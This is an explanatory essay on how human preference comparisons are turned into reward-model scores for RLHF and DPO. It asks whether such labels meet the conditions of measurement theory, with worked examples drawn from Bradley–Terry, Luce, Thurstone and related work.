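# What human preference comparisons measure when they are used as alignment targets

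## How a choice between two answers becomes a training target

In a human preference comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect tens of thousands of these comparisons and train their models to produce the kinds of responses people picked. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers consider it a method of alignment, the effort to make an AI system act as people intend.

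Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is needed because a language model is first trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a document continues, and a likely continuation is often a useless answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in French. The prompt asks for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, replied with three more requests for stories. A version trained with RLHF wrote the story.

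Most readers can tell which of two stories about a frog is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already used such judgments to train simulated robots and systems that played Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which clip was better, typically in three to five seconds. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

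### One comparison, from prompt to record

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Response A suggests an apology, a reason and a new date. Response B suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and leaving the professor to deal with it. A labeller, the person who makes the comparison, reads the prompt and both responses and clicks on A. The database then stores the prompt, the winning response and the losing response as a triplet, called a preference label. The label doesn't record why the labeller chose A or whether they hesitated.

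Researchers influence the comparisons before labellers make them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. The labellers had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted. The instructions also settled much of what "better" meant. Labellers were told to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A labeller who followed the instructions could therefore have compared the same two responses to a dubious request at both stages and chosen a different one each time. The researchers also suspected that the finished model hedged on simple questions partly because they had told labellers to reward humility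 about what one knows.

A more recent dataset also shows how much processing can follow a labeller's choice. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. Each labeller chose among seven options: "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in either direction, or a verdict that neither response was valid. Labellers justified each choice in 10 to 50 words and could search the web but not consult a language model. Three to five people judged every pair independently. The team then dropped any pair that even one labeller had called invalid, kept the three labels closest together, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. They averaged and rounded the remaining labels, and left ties out of reward-model training. This filter makes sense if wide disagreement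 means that somebody missed something, but it also removes the pairs on which people differed most, including those where they may have had good reason to differ.

The firm that hires the annotators may also affect the labels. Labels from one contractor, Scale AI, clustered around a clear "better", while those from another, Translated, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firms train their staff differently or that the second set had easier prompts. Most of this gradation is lost before training, though. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected".

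### From labels to scores

One label records only that A beat B on one occasion. Training calls for more than that: a number for any response at all, including responses that no labeller has seen. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the scores fix the choice probability, meaning how often people would pick A over B if they made the comparison again and again:

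P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log-odds of picking A equal A's score minus the other answer's score, so equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the polite answer to the professor has a score of 1.5 and the rude one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people pick the polite answer 73% of the time. To fit scores to real labels, developers minimise a loss, which for each label is

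loss = −log P(winner over loser)

With natural logarithms, a click on the polite answer adds 0.31 to the total loss, and a click on the rude one adds 1.31. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to minimize this total, so the size of the gap between them comes from how lopsided the votes are. If 100 people compared these two responses and 73 chose the polite one, the total would be smallest at a gap of log(73/27), or about 0.99. A split of 88 to 12 would give a gap of about 2.

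Hardly any pair gets 100 votes, however. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, most comparisons have a label from only one person. To gather comparisons faster, the researchers had labellers rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They then fitted a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Because the same network scores everything, its estimate for the professor's email draws on labels from thousands of other prompts, so single choices can produce graded scores. Even so, reward models trained on one group of labellers predicted only 72.4% of that group's choices and 69.6% of other labellers' choices.

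The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a different amount for each prompt changes no prediction either. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether the advice about the professor is better than a response about tax law. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, at the average score of answers their labellers had written.

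Christiano and colleagues made one more adjustment. The plain formula makes the choice almost certain when the gap between scores is large enough, and they doubted that real people are ever that reliable. They assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. This adjustment treats some clicks as errors, which assumes that there is a correct answer. Accordingly, they describe the score as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments", meaning an attribute that causes the click. The calculation does not depend on this interpretation and will produce scores for practically any set of labels, whether or not such an attribute exists.

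### Two ways to train on the labels

In RLHF proper, the reward model takes over from the people. The language model writes a response to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The quantity to maximise, on average, is

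r(response) − β log(π(response) / π₀(response))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may keep repeating a few high-scoring answers. Labellers preferred the responses of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

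Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the maximisation above has an exact solution: the best model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). Solving for r shows that a response's score equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is the old loss with a new expression for the gap:

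r(A) − r(B) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))

Developers can now train the language model directly on the stored triplets. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the polite answer and halved that of the rude one. The implied gap is then 0.14, and the predicted probability of choosing the polite answer is 53%. If the label favours the polite answer, the loss pushes the two probabilities further apart.

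DPO is simpler to run than standard RLHF, but it relies on the same assumption about people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) distinguishes two approximations in standard RLHF. The first turns pairwise choices into a score for each response, and the second relies on a reward model to extend those scores to unfamiliar responses. DPO removes only the second, so any doubt about what the scores represent also applies to DPO.

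### Where people still compare answers

Developers rely less on human comparisons than they did in 2022. For mathematics and programming, they now often use rewards that a computer can calculate by checking an answer against a known solution or running software tests. For open-ended tasks, many now use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this method, in which a rubric divides quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and the results are combined into a single reward. Some developers also get feedback from an AI system instead of human labellers.

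Comparisons are still in use. Wang and colleagues note that a story's pace or plot has no answer key, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes pairwise preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where answers can't be checked. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) combines them. It trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both for reproducing the choices in a set of pairwise preferences, so the rubrics are judged against comparisons. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), labellers compared plans for repairing damage that an AI agent had done on a computer. The paper gives a reason to collect such comparisons even when a rubric is available. People who share a list of criteria may still weigh them differently from one situation to the next,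 and a reward model can learn those weights from their choices.

It is hard to tell how much the leading companies rely on such labels. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", but does not give the number of labels they produce or their instructions.

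In evaluation, human comparisons range from the basis of a large business to a minor check. Lambert reports that Arena, which ranks models by asking members of the public to compare their answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of offering its tests to companies. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, trains a model on rubrics and other automatic scores and asks three ordinary users to compare answers only as a sanity check.

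### Reliability and validity

All these uses treat the labels as evidence, and the two standard criteria for judging such evidence are reliability and validity. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it reflects the attribute that people take it to measure. Bathroom scales that show 71 kilograms three times in a row are reliable. If a gym used that reading to judge fitness, the reading would be just as reliable but much less valid, since a muscular rower and an unfit office worker can weigh the same.

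The most common check on the reliability of preference labels is agreement between labellers. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but they credit this partly to the earlier removal of outlying labels and disputed pairs. Validity is harder to check, since labellers could agree perfectly because they all see which answer is more helpful or because they all follow the same instructions.

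A measurement can be valid only if there is something for it to measure, so a more basic question is whether a preference label records a preference that already existed or creates one. A thermometer measures a temperature that the room has anyway, and a faulty thermometer shows the wrong one. An exam's pass mark, by contrast, determines who passes. Once the examiners set it at 50, a candidate with 52 has passed, but before they set it there was no fact about who had passed for the mark to match.

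## What comparisons must satisfy to count as measurement

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee of physicists and psychologists whether human sensation can be measured. The members ended up arguing over one example, a scale of loudness based on people's judgments of pairs of tones. When they delivered their final report in 1940, the 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means, and the same disagreement arises over preference labels.

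The physicist Norman Campbell took a strict view of measurement. Luce and Suppes recount in *Representational Measurement Theory* that he thought all measurement had to start from an operation that combines objects so that their quantities add, as lengths do when a surveyor lays two rods end to end, and that psychology had no such operation. Preference labels have none either, since putting two helpful emails together does not make one that is twice as helpful.

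The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped to build the loudness scale, favored a broad definition of measurement. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) defined it as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Reward models meet this definition because fitting the Bradley–Terry model to a set of labels is a rule, but scoring each response by the number of commas in it would also meet it.

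Later theorists took a position in between, keeping Campbell's requirement that the numbers rest on facts an experiment could contradict but dropping the requirement for an operation of adding. Their representational theory of measurement gives exact conditions for deriving numbers from comparisons. Diez dates the start of the mature theory to 1951, when Patrick Suppes published a set of axioms for quantities such as length. The standard treatise is *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky published in 1971.

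### From observed relations to numbers

Suppose a shopkeeper puts pairs of objects on a pan balance and notes which side goes down. In measurement theory, measuring weight means giving each object a number so that the heavier of two objects always has the larger number. A representation theorem states the conditions the observations must meet for such numbers to exist, and a uniqueness theorem states how much freedom remains in choosing them.

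For preference labels, the observed relation is "at least as good as". It must be complete, meaning that for any two responses, one is at least as good as the other, and it must be transitive. For a finite set of responses, these two conditions are enough to represent the relation with numbers. Each response's number is how many responses, itself included, it is at least as good as. If the polite email to the professor beats a terse one, and both beat the rude one, they get 3, 2 and 1. Transitivity makes this work, because the polite email beats everything the terse one beats. The conditions are also necessary. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, then A's number would have to be larger than itself.

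The numbers 100, 2 and 1 represent the same comparisons as 3, 2 and 1, and so do any other three numbers in the same order. A scale on which only the order of the numbers matters is an ordinal scale. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals.

Ties can violate these conditions even when there is a quantity to measure. A labeller comparing three drafts of a letter, each very slightly better than the last, might see no difference between the first and second or between the second and third, yet prefer the third to the first. "Equally good" is then not transitive. Luce and Suppes describe a structure for such cases, the semiorder, in which people prefer A to B only if A's number exceeds B's by more than a fixed threshold. So when an axiom fails, the right response may be to keep the quantity and change how it is represented.

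### From an order to equal intervals

Stevens classified scales by the changes that leave their information intact:

| Scale | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any swap of labels | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
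| Ratio | multiplying by a positive number | length in feet or inches |

A researcher who chooses a row of this table implicitly makes empirical assumptions about the variable being measured (Narens, 1981). An interval scale, for example, requires an ordering of the differences between responses as well as of the responses themselves. Observations must show whether the step from the rude email to the terse one is larger than the step from the terse one to the polite one. These steps must also combine consistently. If the step from A to B is at least as large as the step from D to E, and the step from B to C is at least as large as the step from E to F, then the step from A to C must be at least as large as the step from D to F.

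Comparing the differences between a few responses gives more information than a ranking but less than an interval scale. If A beats B by more than B beats C, the scores of A, B and C could be 10, 2 and 0, or 3, 1 and 0, but not 10, 9 and 0. The theorems that establish an interval scale assume a set of objects rich enough to fill the gaps between scores, and some of their conditions cannot be tested directly.

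Labellers can supply an ordering of differences by choosing between "slightly better" and "much better", as they did for HelpSteer3. An ordering could also come from trade-offs, through additive conjoint measurement, which applies when two separate factors, such as the size of a reward and the delay before it arrives, affect one preference. Debreu and, independently, Luce and Tukey worked out this theory in the 1960s. Luce and Suppes credit it with persuading psychologists that measurement does not need an operation like laying Campbell's rods end to end.

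Suppose somebody finds £10 in a month as good as £20 in six months, and £20 today as good as £40 in a month. If the value of a reward is the sum of a value for its size and a value for its delay, this person must also find £10 today as good as £40 in six months, because adding the two equations cancels the other terms. An experimenter can test this prediction. If people's choices pass this test and a few related ones, the values of size and delay can both be measured on interval scales, even though nobody was asked how much better one reward is than another. In principle, a developer could run the same test on responses that vary in two factors, such as accuracy and length.

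### What choice probabilities add

Preference labels usually get their spacing from a third source, the share of votes. In 1860 the physicist Gustav Fechner built a scale of sensation on the assumption that differences are equal if people notice them equally often. Luce and Suppes object that Fechner postulated this without establishing an empirical property to justify it. Bradley–Terry scores rely on the same kind of assumption, since an 80–20 vote counts as a larger difference than a 70–30 vote. Three forms of stochastic transitivity, the quadruple condition and the product rule are increasingly strict conditions that votes would have to meet to support it.

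Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Stochastic transitivity limits how often they may choose A over C:

- The weak form requires at least 50%, so that a response that usually beats B also usually beats whatever B usually beats.
- The moderate form requires at least the smaller of the two probabilities, here 70%.
- The strong form requires at least the larger, here 80%.

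An ordinal scale needs the weak form, if "A is at least as good as B" means that people choose A at least half the time. Sensible people can violate the strong form. For example, two quite different emails to the professor, A and B, might split the vote evenly. If a typo in A is then corrected, nearly everyone, say 95%, will prefer the corrected version to the original. The strong form then requires at least 95% to prefer the corrected version to B as well, although one typo is unlikely to settle a choice between such different emails. The moderate form would be satisfied if 51% preferred it to B.

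Comparisons are difficult to treat as measurement because a tiny improvement can be very easy to see. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) analyse a model in which options can be more differentiated in some pairs than in others. They note that the classic models of Debreu (1958) and Luce (1959) leave out this variation and impose strong transitivity.

Debreu's model rests on the quadruple condition. For any four responses,

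P(A over B) ≥ P(C over D) exactly when P(A over C) ≥ P(B over D)

If probabilities reflect differences in score, then whenever A is preferred to B at least as often as C is to D, A must also be preferred to C at least as often as B is to D. This is because r(A) − r(B) ≥ r(C) − r(D) becomes r(A) − r(C) ≥ r(B) − r(D) when two terms are moved across. Debreu proved a converse, that if votes satisfy this condition and the set of responses is rich enough to produce every intermediate probability, then there are scores on an interval scale whose differences put the probabilities in the right order. The proof does not assume any particular formula for turning a difference into a probability.

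For language models, the condition can be tested only within a prompt. If A and B answer one prompt and C and D answer another, testing it requires comparisons across prompts, which labellers never make. A reward model still treats a 73% vote on either prompt as the same difference in score. Comparisons within a prompt could contradict this way of spacing the scores, but using the same spacing across prompts is a convention that the data can't contradict.

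The Bradley–Terry model goes further than Debreu's and fixes the formula. Its test is the product rule:

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

For three responses A, B and C, the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must have the same product as the probabilities of the three opposite preferences. Equivalently, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If the odds of A over B are 4 to 1 and the odds of B over C are 7 to 3, the odds of A over C must be 28 to 3, a probability of about 0.903.

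### Luce's axiom and Thurstone's model

Two different ideas about how people choose lead to this sort of prediction. One is the choice axiom, which Luce proposed in 1959 and which also covers choices among more than two options. It requires the odds of choosing A rather than B to stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight. In the example, A, B and C have weights of 28, 7 and 3, so people offered all three would pick A 74% of the time, B 18% and C 8%. With only two options, the axiom reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, and the Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of the weight.

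Copies are a problem for the axiom. If a near-duplicate of A is added to the three responses, the axiom implies that the two versions together will get about 85% of the choices. It is hard to see why a copy should take votes from B and C. Ordinary preference labels cannot reveal this problem because they record only choices between two responses.

In the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory, each option produces an inner value in the person choosing. This value fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option whose value is higher at that moment. The simplest version, Case V, assumes that the fluctuations are independent, normally distributed and equally large for every option. If 80% of votes favor A over B, the average values of A and B are then 0.84 standard deviations apart, where the standard deviation is that of the difference between two values. If 70%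 favor B over C, the gap is 0.52. Adding the unrounded gaps gives 1.37, so the predicted probability of choosing A over C is about 0.914.

The two predictions, 0.903 and 0.914, differ by about one percentage point. Even someone who knew the other two probabilities exactly would need nearly 3,000 comparisons of A with C before that difference reached twice the standard error, and most pairs in an RLHF dataset are compared only once. The models' predictions differ by a larger factor for very lopsided pairs. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that C beats A about once in 10,000 comparisons, and Case V about once in 600,000. But people sometimes click the wrong button, and those errors would far outnumber the wins for C that either model predicts.

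Thurstone suggested that researchers try distributions other than the normal. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that if the inner values follow a skewed distribution called the double exponential, Thurstone's theory gives exactly the same predictions as Luce's axiom. Other distributions also match the axiom for pairs, so no amount of pairwise data could distinguish them. Researchers could distinguish them using choices among three options, where only the double exponential matches the axiom.

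Yellott also derives this distribution from a premise about choice. Someone offered a coffee, a tea and a glass of milk should presumably be as likely to choose coffee as they would be if offered the same number of identical cups of each. Within Thurstone's framework, only the double exponential guarantees this. The premise covers only cases where every option is multiplied equally, so it doesn't remove the problem of copying A alone. That problem likely comes from the independence assumption, because whatever makes someone like A more today will probably make them like its copy more as well.

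Luce's axiom restricts only observable choices, whereas Thurstone's theory postulates a fluctuating inner value. Even a perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry model would support both equally well, so it would not show whether the labeller consulted an inner value.

### When the votes do not fit

Now suppose the actual vote for A over C comes in at 75%, with so many voters that chance can be ruled out.

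| Condition | Required P(A over C) | Does 0.75 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 | yes |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 0.7 | yes |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.8 | no |
| Quadruple condition | more than 0.8 | no |
| Product rule (Bradley–Terry) | about 0.903 | no |
| Thurstone's Case V | about 0.914 | no |

The order of the three responses is clearly A, then B, then C, but their spacing is inconsistent. B beats C head to head, yet C does better against A (25%) than B does (20%). Ranking B and C by direct votes therefore gives the opposite result from ranking them by performance against A. Luce and Suppes give the general result that strong transitivity holds when these two ways of ranking responses always agree.

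Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these votes would produce scores that look like any others, even though they do not reproduce the votes. With equally many votes on each pair, the scores that minimize the loss predict 73%, 63% and 82%, where the real figures are 80%, 70% and 75%. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split a set of average margins between items into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a circular part, which they cannot. In their simplest example, the items keep a transitive order as long as the circular part is less than twice as strong as the linear part, so a dataset can contain a good deal of circularity without a visible cycle.

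The votes are still compatible with a latent quantity. Suppose A, B and C have average inner values of 0.70, 0.53 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.05 and 1, so that people's opinion of B varies little and their opinion of C varies a lot. Thurstone's theory then predicts the observed votes of 80%, 70% and 75%. Case V fails here because it assumes that all opinions fluctuate equally. In *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, Morrison derived 42 models by relaxing the assumptions of Case V and found that stochastic transitivity can fail in most of them. A violation of the strong form is therefore evidence against a particular link between quality and choice, but only weak evidence against the existence of quality itself.

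Most preference datasets could not reveal the violation. The product rule characterises the Bradley–Terry model when data exist for every pair. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* notes that researchers often cannot collect the data that the classic tests require, and derives a test for whatever choice sets they have. But if labellers compare A with B and B with C and never A with C, no test can detect a violation, because some set of scores will match any two votes. When a labeller ranks several responses, as Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did, the pairs extracted from that ranking are transitive whatever the labeller thinks.

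### Which statements about scores mean anything

A scale's type determines which claims its numbers can support. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is true in Celsius if the temperatures are 20 and 10 degrees, but false in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A statement about measurements is meaningful, in the technical sense, if every permitted change of scale leaves its truth value unchanged. "The temperature rose twice as much on Monday as on Tuesday" meets this condition for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

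Ordinal scores fix only the order of observations, so comparing their averages is not meaningful. Luce and Suppes give an example with two sets of observations, one with the values 1, 4 and 5 and the other with 2, 3 and 6. The second set has the higher mean. The same observations could be given the values 1, 5 and 6 in the first set and 2, 2.1 and 6.1 in the second without changing their order, and then the first set has the higher mean. The first set has the higher median in both cases.

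*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) applies a similar distinction to language models. One measure is how often a model scores the preferred response in a pair higher, and another is the average margin by which it does so. If the model scores the preferred response higher in 720 of 1,000 pairs, that count stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores, while the average margin depends on their scale.

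Even a perfect Bradley–Terry fit doesn't determine which scale to use. The weights in Luce's version and their logarithms give the same choice probabilities, but they can rank averages differently. Suppose one chatbot writes two answers with logarithmic scores of 0 and 2, and another writes two with scores of 0.9 and 1.2. The second chatbot has the higher average score, 1.05 against 1. If we convert the scores to weights, the first has the higher average, 4.2 against 2.9. Luce and Suppes discuss the same problem for two scales of utility and answer that the right scale depends on the question. The choice of scale is relevant to RLHF because RLHF maximises an average of the logarithmic scores.

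### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that his colleagues build tests for attributes such as intelligence without taking the most important step, which is to establish empirically whether those attributes have the structure of a quantity. An attribute could have an order but no unit for expressing differences. Luce and Suppes report that Michell is especially harsh on Stevens, who asked listeners to judge the ratios between loudnesses and concluded that the answers formed a ratio scale. Michell considers that conclusion little more than a play on the word "ratio".

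The same criticism seems to apply to reward modelling. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that differences in quality have sizes. Developers usually check the fitted scores by counting how many new choices they predict, which was 72.4% for the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues. But predicting a winner only requires getting the order right, so a reward model could get the sizes of the differences badly wrong and still do just as well on this check.

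Some theorists accept the objection and work out how to test the assumptions. Louis Narens derived two predictions that should hold for listeners if Stevens's method is sound. Asking a listener to make a tone twice as loud, and then to make the result three times as loud, should give the same loudness as asking for the steps in reverse order. It should also give the same loudness as asking once for six times as loud. Ellermeier and Faulhammer tested both predictions in 2000. The order of the steps made no difference, as predicted, but doubling and then tripling did not match a single request for six times as loud. So listeners were consistent enough to suggest that they were judging a quantity, but "three times as loud" did not mean three times. This seems to me the best answer to Michell, because it shows that such assumptions can be tested and can pass or fail.

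A second, statistical reply is that human answers are noisy, so exact axioms will always fail somewhere, and researchers do better to fit a model with an explicit error term and check how well it matches the data. This is reasonable as long as they also test the spacing between the model's scores. With preference labels, however, Bradley–Terry scores get their spacing entirely from the noise. If everybody always chose A over B and B over C, the best-fitting gaps would grow without limit and only the order would be meaningful. The spacing is informative if people waver more when two responses are closer in quality. But if an 80–20 vote means that four people in five have one taste and the fifth has another, it shows how many people share each taste, not how large the difference in quality is.

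Stevens admitted that most psychological scales are ordinal and that, strictly, nobody should calculate means from them, but he saw a "pragmatic sanction" for doing so because it often leads to fruitful results. A developer could defend using reward model scores in the same way, since training on them produces chatbots that people prefer. That is a good reason to use the scores, but it doesn't show that they measure anything.

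*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) extends Michell's demand to AI research. It proposes to build a theory of AI measurement partly on the representational theory. The paper reports no experiments and mostly concerns the capabilities of AI systems. On a leaderboard, for example, Perrier would allow the claim that one model is better than another, but no claim about how much better. Perrier also suggests that anyone who claims to have measured something should state four things: the objects and their observed relations, the number system, the mapping between them, and the permitted changes of scale.

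For a reward model, three of these are easy to supply. The numbers are the real numbers, the mapping is the neural network, and the Bradley–Terry formula permits adding a constant to all the rewards for a given prompt. The observed relations are harder to supply because a developer would have to specify whose choices count and under what instructions, and then show that those choices satisfy the product rule.

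## The view that labels are noisy readings of a real quantity

Christiano and colleagues treated preference labels as noisy measurements when they described a response's score as a latent factor behind the labeller's judgments. On this view, each response has a value for the labeller, each label measures that value with some error, and enough labels reveal it. Labels can vary even though the value is real, just as a cheap kitchen scale can give slightly different readings for the same parcel, which can be averaged to estimate its weight.

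On this view, the value of a response is settled when the labeller reads it, given what they care about, and being asked to compare it with another response only reveals that value. The value can't exist earlier, because nobody has an opinion of a response they haven't read.

### Random utility as a claim about minds

The mathematics comes from Thurstone's theory of fluctuating inner values. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts with one observer who compares the same specimens, such as samples of handwriting, many times. Thurstone infers the fluctuation from the observer's contradictory answers. He then extends the theory to groups in which each person judges each pair once, which is closer to how developers collect preference labels. He considers this extension safe unless the group is "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features.

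The view that labels are noisy readings of a real quantity goes further than Thurstone did. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and said that nobody had any idea what physical reality it might have. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he added that no objective criterion determines whether a single judgment is correct. The only support for the scale is that all the observed proportions are consistent with one another.

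Economists later developed the idea as random utility. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two versions. In the first, each option has a fixed "core" value, which the person perceives with error. In the second, the preferences themselves change from one trial to the next, and each choice follows correctly from the preferences held at the time. Labels are noisy readings of one quantity only in the first version. Suppose a labeller picks the polite email to the professor on Monday and the terse one on Tuesday. One of those choices was a mistake under the first version, but under the second both were right, because the labeller cared more about brevity on Tuesday.

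### Borsboom's two conditions

The psychologist Denny Borsboom took the realist position that Thurstone avoided. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the results. Preference labels would therefore be a valid measure of helpfulness if responses really differ in helpfulness and those differences affect which ones people click.

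In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom defends the first condition, that the attribute exists, by asking how a test could measure people's attitude to nuclear energy if attitudes did not exist. If the attribute exists but has no effect on the results, the test measures something else or nothing. On this view, a test is either valid or not, so even very noisy labels would be valid as long as helpfulness had some influence on them.

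Borsboom's account is stricter than the influential one Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, which counts a test as valid if its correlations with other tests match those a theory predicts. Borsboom treats such correlations as evidence about validity, which depends on what causes the scores. A reward model's accuracy would be the same kind of evidence.

Developers often talk as if preference labels measure a real quantity, such as when they speak of estimating scores or removing mistaken labels. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that such talk makes sense only if there is a true value to be wrong about. This is a fair point about estimation, but a developer who calls a label mistaken may only mean that it breaks the written instructions, which doesn't require an inner value.

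### What reward modelling has to assume

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out three assumptions that lead from a real quantity to the Bradley–Terry formula:

1. Every response to a prompt has a fixed utility.
2. Each labeller adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the response with the higher total.
3. The difference between a labeller's biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal.

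A response with a utility one unit higher than its rival's then loses only when the labeller's biases favour the rival by more than one unit. This happens 27% of the time, so the response wins 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the difference in biases is normally distributed instead, the same reasoning gives Thurstone's model.

The first assumption is stronger than it may look, because it makes the utility the same for everyone. If a vegetarian labeller marks down a recipe for beef stew, the model treats this as bias, just as it would a misreading. Sun and colleagues note that the formula also follows if the scores are fixed and the randomness is in each comparison.

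The third assumption is also puzzling when a labeller compares the polite, terse and rude emails in pairs. The labeller's bias for polite over terse, plus the bias for terse over rude, must equal the bias for polite over rude. But the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Each standard logistic variable has a variance of about 3.29, so the sum would have a variance of about 6.58, twice what the assumption allows for polite over rude.

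The first two differences are not independent, because the bias for the terse email appears in both with opposite signs. When that bias is unusually high, the first difference shrinks and the second grows. Sun and colleagues show that the difference between any two biases is exactly standard logistic if the bias for each response is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, another name for the double exponential in Yellott's result. Each bias then has a variance of about 1.64.

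This makes the assumptions consistent but not necessarily realistic. For example, a labeller who hates exclamation marks will be biased against every response that contains them.

If the assumptions hold, sparse data are less of a problem than they seem. On a public leaderboard that Sun and colleagues describe, people had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, enough to estimate a score for each chatbot directly. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can still recover the true utilities, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows, provided that similar responses have similar utilities. The proof assumes, but does not show, that such utilities exist.

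### Evidence in favour

The simplest argument for the view is that reward models predict choices they have never seen. *DualEval* (2026) checked two of them, one proprietary and one public, against human choices in four domains, leaving out ties:

| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
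| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Guessing would score 50%. The public model's result on coding is only about two standard errors above that, but the other results are well above 50%. Leaving out ties probably raised both models' scores, since it removes pairs that people found hard to choose between.

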